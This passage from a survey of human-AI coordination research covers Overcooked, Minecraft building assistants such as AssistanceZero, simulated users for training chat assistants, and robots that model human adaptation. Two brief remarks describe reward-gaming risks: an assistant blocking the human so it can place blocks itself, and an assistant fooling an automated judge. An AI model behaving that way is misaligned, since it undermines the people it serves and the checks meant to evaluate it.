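Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation of their results. Cloned players behave more randomly than self-play agents, so training with a cloned player exposes an agent to more varied situations, and this variety might matter more than the cloned player's resemblance to people. They thought this explanation unlikely because population-based training should also have produced robust agents and didn't. But their population had only three agents, which learned together, and Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) point out in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that agents who train together on a shared reward tend to play alike.

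Their method, fictitious co-play, avoids this by training the partners separately. They train 32 self-play agents from different random starting weights and keep three versions of each: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. Different agents settle on different conventions, and the earlier versions stand in for less skilled players. A new agent then trains with all 96, which no longer change. It maximises

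(1/96) Σ J(π_i, π_R),

where π_i is the policy of partner i. In the terms of this reference, this is a best response to a fixed human model, in which the human is equally likely to be any of the 96 partners. The designer has replaced recordings of people with a guess about how varied they are. The agent has a memory, so it can adjust during a game as it sees what its partner does.

The half-trained and untrained partners turned out to be essential. These are the average numbers of soups delivered in simulated games:

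| Test partner | Trained with all 96 versions | Trained with the 32 finished agents only |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned human | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| New self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agent | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The number of agents mattered less. With the cloned human, the average rose from 8.4 soups with 4 agents to 10.6 with 32, and only to 10.8 with 128.

Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each, with a mix of agents and kitchens. People delivered significantly more soups with the fictitious co-play agent than with a best response to a cloned human, a self-play agent or an agent from a jointly trained population (p < 0.001 for each). The fictitious co-play agent did at least as well as the others in every kitchen. As in Carroll and colleagues' study, the best response to the clone beat self-play (p < 0.001), but it was not significantly better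 than the jointly trained agent. People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to the best response to the clone, though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.047).

The fictitious co-play agent's use of the pots helps explain its score. It used both pots almost equally, as did the people in the study, while all the other agents strongly favoured one.

The comparison could have been more favourable to human data. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games in each kitchen and used half of them for the cloned partner, about a third as much data as Carroll and colleagues used. Their clones scored higher than the 2019 clones in three kitchens but lower in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where cloning had struggled before. The study shows that a varied set of artificial partners can beat a model built from a few games, but it leaves open what would happen with a hundred times as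 much human data.

### Varying the kitchen and blocking the route

Carroll and colleagues also suggested training one agent across many kitchens so that it had to learn general ways of cooperating. Jha and colleagues tried this in 2025 with a method called cross-environment cooperation (CEC) and found that even self-play agents trained this way worked well with new partners.

In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), Kang, Lee and colleagues vary the training partners without changing the kitchen. They train pairs of agents with a penalty for coming close to a chosen state. If that state lies on the usual route to the pot, the pair has to learn another route. They penalise a state less often if avoiding it ruins the task, as with picking up a plate. The final agent trains half the time with copies of itself and half the time with partners trained this way, and it is never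 told which states they avoid.

They report these average cross-play scores, with self-play scores in brackets:

| Training method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 32 (158) | 41 (287) | 187 (253) | 10 (200) |
| Fictitious co-play | 107 (103) | 166 (159) | 227 (224) | 140 (128) |
| CEC | 52 (82) | 175 (203) | 219 (221) | 81 (112) |
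| State blocking | 168 (246) | 316 (333) | 256 (257) | 160 (193) |

Self-play's score falls from 200 to 10 in Forced Coordination, where one player can do nothing without the other, but far less in Cramped Room. In Counter Circuit, removing the diverted partners from state blocking cuts its cross-play score from 168 to 38, and removing the copies instead cuts it to 69. In a study with 40 people, the state-blocking agent scored highest in all five kitchens, had the fewest collisions per soup, and received the highest ratings for smooth teamwork.

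Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, train an agent with varied partners in varied kitchens. They first train several self-play agents across randomly generated kitchens and keep early, middle and late versions of six of them. They then train a new agent with all 18 versions in further random kitchens. The new agent also has to predict the next state of the game, which depends on what the partner does, so it must learn something about the partner to predict well.

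In their study, 73 people played Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit with this agent and five others, including fictitious co-play and CEC agents. Pairs with the new agent scored significantly higher than pairs with any of the others, and people rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. The new agent had not trained in either kitchen, while the fictitious co-play agent had trained in both.

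Zhang and colleagues also found that the agent adjusts to its partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it puts its onion in the nearest pot if its partner is skilled, because the partner will probably help fill it. If the partner is less skilled, it puts the onion in the other pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking. A simple classifier could estimate the partner's skill from the agent's internal state. With human partners, its estimates loosely matched the experience they reported.

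The agent's success doesn't seem to come from more varied partners. On a measure of how much partners' choices differed in the same situations, the 2026 partners averaged 0.30, compared with 0.31 for fictitious co-play and 0.43 for a method designed to increase variety. Training in many kitchens and learning to predict the next state may matter more, and removing the prediction task clearly lowered cross-play scores.

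### Whether a model of people still leads

The recent studies no longer test this question. Zhang and colleagues and Kang and colleagues compare their agents with other methods that use no human data. *CooT* (2025), a study with 36 participants, includes a cloned human model as one of the partners, but not an agent trained as a best response to it. The 2021 study remains the main direct comparison with real people, and in it the agent trained with a human model did worse.

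Results from Hanabi suggest that the outcome could change with more data. As described earlier, a best response to a human model did worse than off-belief learning when the model was trained on a small set of recorded games, but better when it was trained on about 100,000. The Overcooked studies described here recorded far less play. The Hanabi result is not conclusive either, because it comes from tests with models that imitate people.

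The newer comparisons also have problems. Kang and colleagues trained both their own agent and their fictitious co-play agent for 30 million steps, while Strouse and colleagues had trained fictitious co-play for a billion. Kang and colleagues also tuned their own agent's settings for each environment. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues tested the other's method, so a different agent scored highest in each group's experiments. Zhang and colleagues tested people in only two kitchens.

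Team scores can also obscure how much each partner contributes. In a human-AI experiment in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people delivered a growing share of the soups over successive games while the pair's performance stayed about the same. A high score might come from an agent that adapts well, or from a person who has learned to do the jobs the agent leaves undone.

Training with more kinds of partner makes an agent safer with unusual people, but the agent learns less about what most people do, which it can learn from human data. Suppose two chefs meet head-on in a corridor and nine people in ten step to their right. A good human model would lead the agent to step right too, so it would be blocked only one time in ten. Separately trained self-play agents might pick the two sides equally often, and an agent trained with them would have no reason to prefer either. It would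 be blocked half the time on a first meeting, though it could adapt afterwards.

Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by adding human-like players to a varied set of partners. They also warn that their method needs a known, fixed reward, because they train every artificial partner to maximise it. An agent trained this way learns to cope with different ways of making the same soup, but not to find out whether the person wants soup at all. To learn that, it would need partners with different goals, whose actions reveal those goals as people's actions do.

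## Building houses in Minecraft with a learned model of the player

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubic blocks, with partners who have different goals. In their Minecraft Building Assistance Game (MBAG), a player builds a house whose plan only she can see, while the assistant watches and joins in. There are about 10^400 possible houses.

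The players move around a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each containing one of ten block types, including air. At each step a player can wait, move in one of six directions, place a block or break one. Placing a block counts as a different action for each type and cell, so there are more than 20,000 actions, though usually only a small share of them are possible. The hidden goal θ is a house plan that gives the block type for every cell. The researchers took the houses from a collection that people had built for an earlier study, and kept some back for testing.

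Let d(s, θ) be the smallest number of placements and breaks that would turn the current grid s into the house θ. When the grid changes from s to s′, both players earn

d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ),

so a correct placement or break by either player earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. (The paper prints the two terms the other way round, which would reward mistakes.)

The assistant sees the grid, both players' positions and who last changed each cell, but not the house plan. The players can't talk, so the assistant has to infer the plan from what the human does. It can give some help while knowing little about the plan, such as digging out the foundation once she has outlined it, but it needs to know the plan in detail to add the final decorations.

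Laidlaw and colleagues take solving this game to mean finding a best response to a fixed human policy, as in the pie example, because an assistant has to predict how people will respond to its actions. An assistant that misunderstands how people communicate could do badly with them, and they cite the Overcooked results as evidence. The kitchen methods for finding a joint optimum would also be infeasible here. Even if the human had only two actions, there would be 2^(10^400) rules assigning an action to each goal, and the faster update that avoids listing the rules still needs a separate value for every goal.

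### Why ordinary reinforcement learning did worse

The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that plays many games and makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. PPO easily learns to build a house when it can see the plan. To train an assistant that couldn't see it, they paired PPO with a simulated player that imitates people, then tested the result on 1,000 games with new houses:

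| Assistant | House completed | Human's placements and breaks | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with a memory of the game so far | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| The same, rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| The same, with an extra training signal for correct blocks | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
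| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO struggles because its reward signal is noisy. Suppose the assistant places a block that has a 60% chance of being right. This earns 0.2 points on average, but each attempt earns either 1 or −1, so the assistant needs about 100 attempts to be fairly sure that the guess is worth making. PPO also credits each action with the rewards that follow it, including those from the human's actions. If each player adds an equally uncertain ±1 at every step, and rewards count for 5% less with each step of delay (the discount in the paper), the assistant needs about 2,000 attempts. Early in training, the clearest pattern is that placing and breaking blocks loses points, so the assistant learns to build almost nothing.

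Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions reduces the noise but also changes its incentives. The researchers warn that such an assistant could gain by stopping the human from placing blocks so that it can place them itself.

### Planning with predictions of the goal and the player

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search, which simulates possible sequences of moves before choosing one. AlphaZero can look ahead because it knows the rules and the score. In MBAG, the next state also depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on θ. AssistanceZero therefore has a network that takes in the history of the game and makes four predictions:

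- which actions are promising for the assistant;
- the value, meaning the total reward to expect from this point;
- the goal, as a probability for each block type in each cell;
- the human's next action.

To choose an action, the assistant runs many simulations. Each one goes as follows:

1. Starting from the current history h, pick an assistant action a_R that has done well in earlier simulations, or that the network favours and the search has rarely tried.
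2. Sample a human action a_H from the network's prediction and work out the next state.
3. Estimate the reward by averaging over possible goals: R̂ = Σ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) p̂(θ | h′). The sum runs over θ, p̂ is the predicted probability of a goal, and h′ is the history with the two new actions added.
4. Continue from h′ until the search reaches a history it hasn't seen before. Take the network's value for that history, and use the total to update the estimate for every action along the way.

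The assistant then favours the actions that the search tried most often. It runs 100 simulations per move in training and 20 when playing with people, about the most the researchers' graphics card could run in real time.

The sum in step 3 covers 10^400 goals, but each action changes one cell, so the assistant needs only the probabilities for that cell. If the network gives stone a 70% chance in a cell, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average.

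The formula uses h′ because the human's move is evidence about the goal. If the network gives stone a 30% chance and the human then places stone, the block is probably correct, but the belief from before her move would count it as a likely mistake. The assistant's move gives no evidence about the goal, so the researchers estimate that move's reward from the belief before it, which makes the estimate less noisy.

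The search can also favor waiting, because the predictions change along each simulated path. Suppose a cell is equally likely to need stone or nothing, and the human is about to build next to it. Placing stone now earns 0 points on average. If her move will raise the probability of stone to 90% or lower it to 10%, with equal chances, the assistant can wait and place stone only in the first case. Waiting earns an average of 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.38 points, and the assistant can build something else in the meantime.

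During training, the network learns to choose the actions that the search favours and to predict the total reward, the true plan and the human's moves. It can therefore learn what houses look like even from games in which its own blocks earned nothing. Its goal predictions tended to overfit to the most recent houses, so the researchers penalised it for departing from its earlier predictions. Without the penalty, the assistant's share of the house fell from 25% to 18% in a smaller test, and without a memory of the game the assistant built nothing useful. Switching off the search after training made almost no difference (27.3% against 27.0%), so AssistanceZero's advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during play.

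### Eight models of the player

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight ways of simulating the player. They recorded 18 games played by five people. The person built alone in half of the games, and an experienced player who couldn't see the plan helped in the other half.

Two of the models are trained by reinforcement learning to build houses quickly, without using these recordings. One uses PPO with a bonus for randomness, which approximates a Boltzmann-rational player, and the other uses AlphaZero. Three more are networks that imitate the recorded players, one trained on the solo games, one on the assisted games and one on both. The last three, called piKL, add a tree search to the imitation networks to find actions that earn more reward but are still likely under the network.

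The researchers measured each model's prediction error, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the action the person actually took. An error of 2 corresponds to giving each actual action a probability of about 14%. They also measured how quickly each model builds on its own:

| Human model | Error on solo games | Error on assisted games | House built after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
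|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation, solo games | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 58% |
| Imitation, assisted games | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 71% |
| Imitation, all games | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL, solo games | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted games | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 92% |
| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
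| Real players | – | – | 42% | 95% |

The models trained only for reward predict people very badly and build far too fast. Models trained by imitation predict people best but build too slowly, probably because small errors accumulate over a game. The piKL models predict slightly less well than those trained by imitation, and build at about the speed of real players. This match in speed is partly the result of tuning. With a stronger search, the piKL model trained on all games had built 60% of the house after 5 minutes, and with a weaker search only 36%.

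The imitation networks predicted people's actions better when they had a memory of earlier play, although the human in the formal game has no memory. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a network with memory can represent a mixture of players, because its predictions can depend on how skilled the player's early moves were.

The researchers trained an AssistanceZero assistant with each of the eight models of the player and tested every assistant with all eight. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall, and the PPO and AlphaZero models the worst. As in the gridworld and Overcooked studies, the most accurate predictor of human actions was not the best model to train with. But the eight test partners included the two models that are least like people. No real player tried the assistants trained with pure imitation, so the evidence that piKL is better comes only from simulation.

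### Results with simulated and real players

The researchers chose the piKL model trained on all the games and compared its assistant with two others. For the first, they generated 10,000 games with an imitation player, removed the house plans, and trained a network to predict the player's next action. It works like an autocomplete tool such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code, and acts only when it is confident about what the human will do. For the second, they trained this network further to imitate the recorded human assistant, which resembles the fine-tuning stage of chatbot training, and tried 540 combinations of settings to find the best. With the piKL player, the results were:

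| Assistant | House completed | Human's placements and breaks | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero had an advantage because it was tested with the same simulated player it had trained with. The researchers didn't compare it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method for training chatbots, in which people rate an assistant's replies. They argue that single moves in a building game are hard to rate because more than half of the assistant's moves are just walking. Without that comparison, the results can't show that assistance games work better than RLHF.

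The human study avoids the first problem. Sixteen people each built one house five times. The first time was practice, and they then built it alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant, in varying order. None of the assistants had seen the house before, and the participants didn't know which assistant they had. They needed significantly fewer placements and breaks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided). On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the human expert.

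Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. In one video that Laidlaw and colleagues published, the assistant builds the walls one block too high, the player breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant helps her break the rest. In another, it continues the roof she has started while she works elsewhere.

### What a fixed player rules out

Laidlaw and colleagues write that solving assistance games produces assistants that complement the user "to achieve optimal joint performance". Because the human model is fixed, "optimal" can only mean the best performance possible with that modeled human. They show that an assistant trained with a simulated player can help real players, but don't measure how far the assistant and player were from the joint optimum.

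A jointly optimal pair could use the human's first few moves as a code for the house. Suppose both players know a catalogue of 1,000 houses. The human can wait or move in six directions, so four steps allow 7^4 = 2,401 different sequences, enough to identify any house in the catalogue. If the players had agreed on a code beforehand, the assistant would know which house to build from the fifth step. No real player would do this, so it makes sense to train an assistant that doesn't expect it.

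The fixed model also leaves little room for more natural kinds of teaching. A player who knew the assistant was watching might first place one block of each wall's material, so that the assistant could start on several walls at once. The piKL player's search assumes the other player does nothing, so it never chooses a block to inform the assistant. Some signalling may still come from the imitation network, because half of its training games included a human assistant. But the simulated player is mostly what the section on cooking called a literal human, and the assistant learns to interpret her as one. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the assistant as understanding pragmatic communication, which is true in the everyday sense that it draws sensible conclusions from what she does.

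An assistant that could see the plan and worked as fast as the human would build about half of the house. AssistanceZero built 26% with the piKL player. A better algorithm could close part of this gap with the same player, but closing another part would require a player who teaches the assistant. The experiments don't measure how large each part is.

It is also unclear whether the real players changed their behaviour. Each built only one house with AssistanceZero, so they had little time to learn how it responds. The researchers counted actions and collected ratings, but they don't report whether players built in a different order or placed blocks to show the assistant something. Players would take fewer actions even if they built exactly as before and skipped what the assistant had finished. A player building alone would also break a wrong block, so doing that isn't a sign of teaching either.

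In the recordings, people seem to have played in much the same way with a helper as without one. The imitation network trained only on solo games predicted the assisted games almost as well (an error of 2.15) as the network trained on the assisted games (2.06). But there were only nine assisted games, and an average over all moves could hide a few informative moves.

### From building blocks to conversations

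Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language-model assistants in the same way. The players' actions would be their chat messages, and θ would be a written task description drawn from a large collection. A language model, perhaps trained further on real chats, would be told to act as a person with that task. Another language model would judge whether the assistant had completed it. For a coding assistant, θ could be a set of tests that the program must pass.

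They expect two advantages over RLHF. An assistant that is rewarded for the whole conversation, and doesn't know the task at the start, has a reason to ask questions. It also has less reason to deceive the simulated user, because the judge sees the task description and wouldn't reward it for doing so. If the user can't see some of the tests, the assistant has a reason to fix bugs that she wouldn't notice. It could still gain by fooling the judge.

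Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used a similar setup in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They gave each simulated user a goal taken from a real conversation, such as making a text more concise, and hid it from the assistant. Two language models that knew the goal scored each conversation, and the assistant learned to raise the score. The researchers varied only the simulated user. One was a language model instructed to play a user, and another was fine-tuned on what real people wrote to chatbots.

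They then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-playing user. Using a larger language model as the role-playing user didn't help, but a larger fine-tuned user produced a better assistant in automated tests.

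Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulated users it hadn't trained with. The judges' scores, out of 100, included:

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-playing user | Trained with role-playing user given personalities | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-playing, with personalities | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
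| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

In the second row, the assistant trained with this user scored 83.8, and the one trained with the fine-tuned user scored 84.8, so the first was not a true best response. Training with the fine-tuned user may have worked better partly because its messages were more varied, which gave the assistant more to learn from.

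### Simulated users who answer questions

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to ask about details missing from a request. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and had a language model turn the rest into a short request for an image. A simulated user who knew the full description answered the assistant's questions, and the assistant's reward was the share of missing details it recovered.

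The trained assistant recovered 78.2% of the missing details when it could ask one question per detail, compared with 27.7% before training. When it couldn't ask questions, it recovered 13.6%, slightly less than the 14.8% before training, so the gain came from asking better questions rather than guessing better. The researchers then had 76 people each try to reproduce images they were shown, answering questions for as long as they liked. People matched the images significantly better with the trained assistant, with fewer questions and in less time.

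The simulated user in this study answers only what the assistant asks. An impatient version stops early, after a number of answers set at the start, regardless of which questions the assistant asks. A real person would probably lose patience sooner with dull questions. Training with the impatient user brought no clear benefit, even in tests with impatient users. In those tests, the assistant trained with impatient users recovered 65.9% of the details, and the one trained with patient users recovered 69.1%.

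Other researchers are trying to make simulated users more realistic. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that language models trained as assistants are poor at playing users, and that assistants do worse in conversations with a model trained on real users' messages. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) distinguishes simulated users that behave unlike people from automatic scores that differ from people's judgments of whether a task succeeded. Chat logs record what users wrote but usually not why, so *MIMESIS* (2026) trains its simulated user to reason before it replies.

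*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes simulated users that also rate the assistant privately, and these ratings serve as the assistant's reward. This removes the need for a separate judge and cuts computation by more than half. But an error in the simulated user can then distort both the human's simulated behaviour and the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues' proposal keeps the two separate.

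A designer can also train an assistant without a simulated user. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant trained on existing text to maximize the programmer's ability to shape the result, without inferring her goal. In an 18-person study, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time (p = 0.015), although it made 38% fewer suggestions.

Suh and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated user must stay realistic as the assistant changes during training. They fine-tuned theirs on conversations people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024, and it doesn't change while the assistant improves. People may write shorter requests once they discover that a new assistant asks good questions, but the simulated user can't learn how they would do this from conversations with older assistants. Suh and colleagues suggest retraining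 the simulated user repeatedly, much as Carroll and colleagues suggested for Overcooked.

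## People who adapt to the robot

People who use a machine learn what it can do, stop asking for what it gets wrong, and rearrange their work around it. A designer can build this learning into the human model instead of repeatedly retraining a simulated user to keep up. The robot then plans for how its actions will change what the person does.

In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017) model how a person adapts to a robot arm that helps them clear a table. The two share one reward, as in an assistance game, but the robot knows the reward and the person doesn't. The person has to learn what the robot can do by working with it.

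### A robot that fails on purpose

The person can put two cups in a blue bin, move the bins, or empty a bottle of water. The robot can stay idle, put the nearest bottle in a red bin, or try to do this with both bottles. It has two weaknesses that she doesn't know about. It is unaware of a green bin in its way, so when it reaches for a bottle it may push the green bin into the blue one and knock the blue bin off the table, cups and all. Its motors are also too weak to lift the far bottle when it is full. The score for a round is the number of objects in the bins at the end:

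| | She clears the cups | She also moves the bin | She also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stays idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Robot picks up the nearest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Robot picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The model treats this table as a reward matrix R. The person has her own matrix, R_H, which may be wrong. Each round goes as follows:

1. The robot chooses a row.
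2. She sees the robot's choice and picks the column with the highest value in that row of R_H.
3. Both receive the true reward from R.
4. With probability α she learns the true values in that row. Otherwise she learns nothing.

The person never forgets a row of the payoff matrix, and learning one row gives her no information about the others. Nikolaidis and colleagues call this partial adaptation. An earlier model from the same group assumed that a person adapts by adopting the robot's whole policy at once.

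At the start, she clears the cups whatever the robot does, because she has no reason to do more. The researchers set α to 0.9 and the game to three rounds. Suppose the robot goes for both bottles every time. In round 1 it fails and they score 0. By round 2 she has learned to move the bin and empty the bottle with probability 0.9, for an average of 3.6. If she hasn't, the second failure gives her another chance, so by round 3 the probability is 0.99 and the average is 3.96. The same arithmetic gives the value of other plans:

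| Robot's plan | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Nearest bottle each time | 1 | 2.8 | 2.98 | 6.78 |
| Nearest bottle, then both, then both | 1 | 0 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Both bottles each time | 0 | 3.6 | 3.96 | 7.56 |

The best robot therefore fails in front of her right away, so that she learns early. With two rounds, staying idle would earn 4 and trying for both bottles only 3.6, so the lesson would come too late to be worth giving. With three rounds, it is worth giving if α is above about 63%.

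The researchers compared this robot with one that assumed complete adaptation, where the person learns the whole table with probability 0.9 whichever row the robot plays. That robot starts with the nearest bottle because it expects the small accident with the bin to teach her about the heavy bottle too. It expects to earn 1 + 3.6 + 3.96 = 8.56, but it earns 4.6 with a person who learns one row at a time.

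Sixty people from a university campus each played three rounds with one robot. In half of the groups, the experimenter asked after each round what the person would do if the robot repeated its action, and typed the answer into the robot's program. Without these answers, the robot that assumed partial adaptation earned 42% more than the other robot, and with them it earned 52% more (p < 0.001 for the overall difference). Having the answers made no significant difference. This may be because, in the model, knowing whether the person has learned raises the expected total only from 7.56 to 7.60.

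The gap was smaller than the 64% that the table implies, partly because people did things the model left out. Three of the eleven people emptied the bottle in round 1, before they had any reason to think it mattered, and explained that there was enough time. People also learned more slowly than the researchers had assumed. Only 73% gave the best reply in round 2, though everyone did by round 3. Even with α at 0.73, the robot's plan of going for both bottles would still earn about 6.6, more than any other plan in the table.

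The experiment used one task, and people had help understanding the robot's failure. When it failed to lift the bottle, they learned that it had exceeded its torque limits, and the experimenter had briefly explained torque. People with less help might need a lower α. In simulations with 1,000 random reward tables for each game length, the robot that assumed partial adaptation did better over a wide range of lengths, but its advantage shrank in long games because everyone eventually learns.

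Nikolaidis and colleagues also prove that planning is easy if the robot can see what she has learned. Once she knows a row, the robot should keep playing the best row she knows until the end. A lesson helps in every remaining round, so any lesson worth giving later is better given earlier. In this case, finding the best plan takes time proportional to the number of rows times the number of rounds. If the robot can't see what she has learned, each row can be in one of three states: never played, played but perhaps not learned, or known. A robot with ten actions then has to plan over 3^10 = 59,049 combinations.

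Formally, the robot still plays a best response to a fixed model of the human, as the pie-baking robot does. The designer fixes the rule by which the human learns, and her knowledge becomes part of the state. But under this rule the robot can change what she does, so its best response can lead the pair to the joint optimum of 4 points a round. If the model had assumed that she always just clears the cups, the robot would have stayed idle.

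### Committing to a policy first

A robot that knows the reward can decide which habits are worth teaching, but in an assistance game only the person knows the reward, so the robot has to learn about her goal while she learns about its behaviour. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, study this problem as a series of episodes. In each episode, the robot first commits to a policy and shows it to the person. She responds with her own policy, which the robot uses to improve its estimate of the reward. In their main example, she moves a cart through a maze, and the robot decides which doors to unlock. The robot's policy is in effect a maze layout, which she sees before planning her route.

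Game theorists call this a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, game. Its solution is the policy that gives the leader the highest reward once the follower has replied. When both players receive the same reward and the follower always replies optimally, this solution is the robot's half of the joint optimum, as the first section noted. Suppose the robot commits to π_R^opt. The human's half of the optimal pair is one possible reply and would achieve J_max, so her best reply achieves at least that much. No pair of policies achieves more than J_max, so no other commitment can do better.

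The argument fails if the rewards differ, because the reply that is best for her may lower the robot's reward. When the robot commits first, it also settles which equilibrium the players reach. For example, if it announces how it reads the red and blue buttons, the players don't need to agree on a code. *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play* (Bansal, Xu and colleagues, 2020) leaves the choice to the person and has the robot infer which equilibrium she is playing, though each player in its task has its own goal.

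All of this depends on her seeing the robot's whole policy. A maze layout is easy to show, but a cooking policy whose next step depends on everything both players have done so far is much harder. Kleine Büning and colleagues leave the case where she sees only the robot's actions to future work.

### When the follower makes mistakes

The result also depends on the human responding optimally. Suppose the robot can open a short route, worth 10 if she turns the correct way and 0 otherwise, or a long route worth 9 whichever way she turns. The joint optimum uses the short route. But a Boltzmann-rational human with β = 0.2 turns the correct way 88% of the time, so the short route earns 8.8 on average, and the robot should commit to the long one.

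Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that with such a follower, there may be no commitment that is best from every starting point. As the cooking section showed, improving the robot's response to a wrong choice can lower the average, because she then makes that choice more often. Suppose the wrong choice leads to a dead end where the robot can commit to opening a back door. If she is already in the dead end, the robot should open the door, but if she is still choosing where to go, it may do better to keep the door locked.

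This is a problem for the usual planning methods, which work backwards from the end of the game and assume that the best plan for a later state is also part of the best plan for an earlier one. Kleine Büning and colleagues propose approximate methods that track separate values for the two players. In their tests, accounting for the human's mistakes reliably improved performance.

### Learning the reward from her replies

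Because the robot chooses the maze, it also affects what it can learn from the human's choices. Suppose she wants gold most and silver second. If both doors are open, she goes to the gold, and the robot learns only that she values gold more. The robot can learn more by always opening the silver door and opening the gold door with probability p, so that going for the gold is a gamble. If she chooses silver when p = 0.6 and gold when p = 0.7, silver must be worth between 60% and 70% as much to her as gold.

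For a full maze, the robot can write down exactly which reward functions fit a reply. Let r list the reward in each state, and let P be the matrix of transition probabilities when both players follow their policies. Let P_a be the same matrix if she takes action a instead. If she replies optimally, then for every action a,

(P − P_a)(I − γP)⁻¹ r ≥ 0.

The product (I − γP)⁻¹ r is the value of each state under the two policies. The inequality requires that, in every state, the action she chose lead on average to states at least as valuable as action a would have. Each new maze adds inequalities, and the robot keeps only the reward functions that satisfy all of them. It then picks one, commits to the policy that would be jointly optimal for it, and watches how she responds.

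Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that the robot's average loss goes to zero if every wrong guess that leads to a poor joint policy can be exposed by one of the human's optimal replies. This condition can fail. If the robot wrongly guesses that the treasure is in the east and opens only the eastern doors, the human may go east regardless of what she wants, and the robot will never find out that it was wrong. The method never has the robot try a maze just to learn from it.

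They also show that if the robot can create any transition probabilities it likes, there is a robot policy with an optimal human reply that fits only the true reward function, up to its scale and zero point. The proof uses the true reward to build this policy, so a robot couldn't find it without already guessing the reward correctly. The policy also makes the human exactly indifferent between two actions in all but one state, and the robot would learn less if she broke those ties differently.

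In the experiments, the maze was a 7 × 7 grid with three rewards worth 1, 2 and 3, and the robot could unlock two of the four doors around the cart at each step. The researchers compared their interactive method with ordinary IRL, which learned from responses to only one randomly chosen robot policy. After a few episodes, the robot using the interactive method lost much less reward per episode. The same was true when the partner made mistakes (β = 10) and the robot saw only one path through each maze. Seeing paths through new mazes helped more than seeing additional paths through the same maze. Every partner was simulated, and each result is an average over 5 or 10 runs.

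The simulated partner adapts to the current maze but doesn't plan for the next one. She never takes a slightly worse route to show the robot where the treasure is, as the teachers in the earlier sections would. To include such teaching, a model has to give her an objective that depends on what the robot learns over many rounds.

### Measuring loss against the best pair

A learner's regret is the reward it loses over many rounds compared with some benchmark. *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) bounds the regret of an agent whose partner keeps changing her policy in ways the agent can't predict. If her policy changes between episodes by at most about T^(−a), where T is the number of episodes, the regret grows no faster than T^(max(1 − 3a/7, 1/4)). For a = 1 this is T^(4/7). The average regret per episode shrinks towards zero whenever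 a is above zero, so the agent can adapt to a partner who changes slowly. If she can change a lot every episode, no fast algorithm can guarantee this, assuming that a well-known learning problem is as hard as researchers believe.

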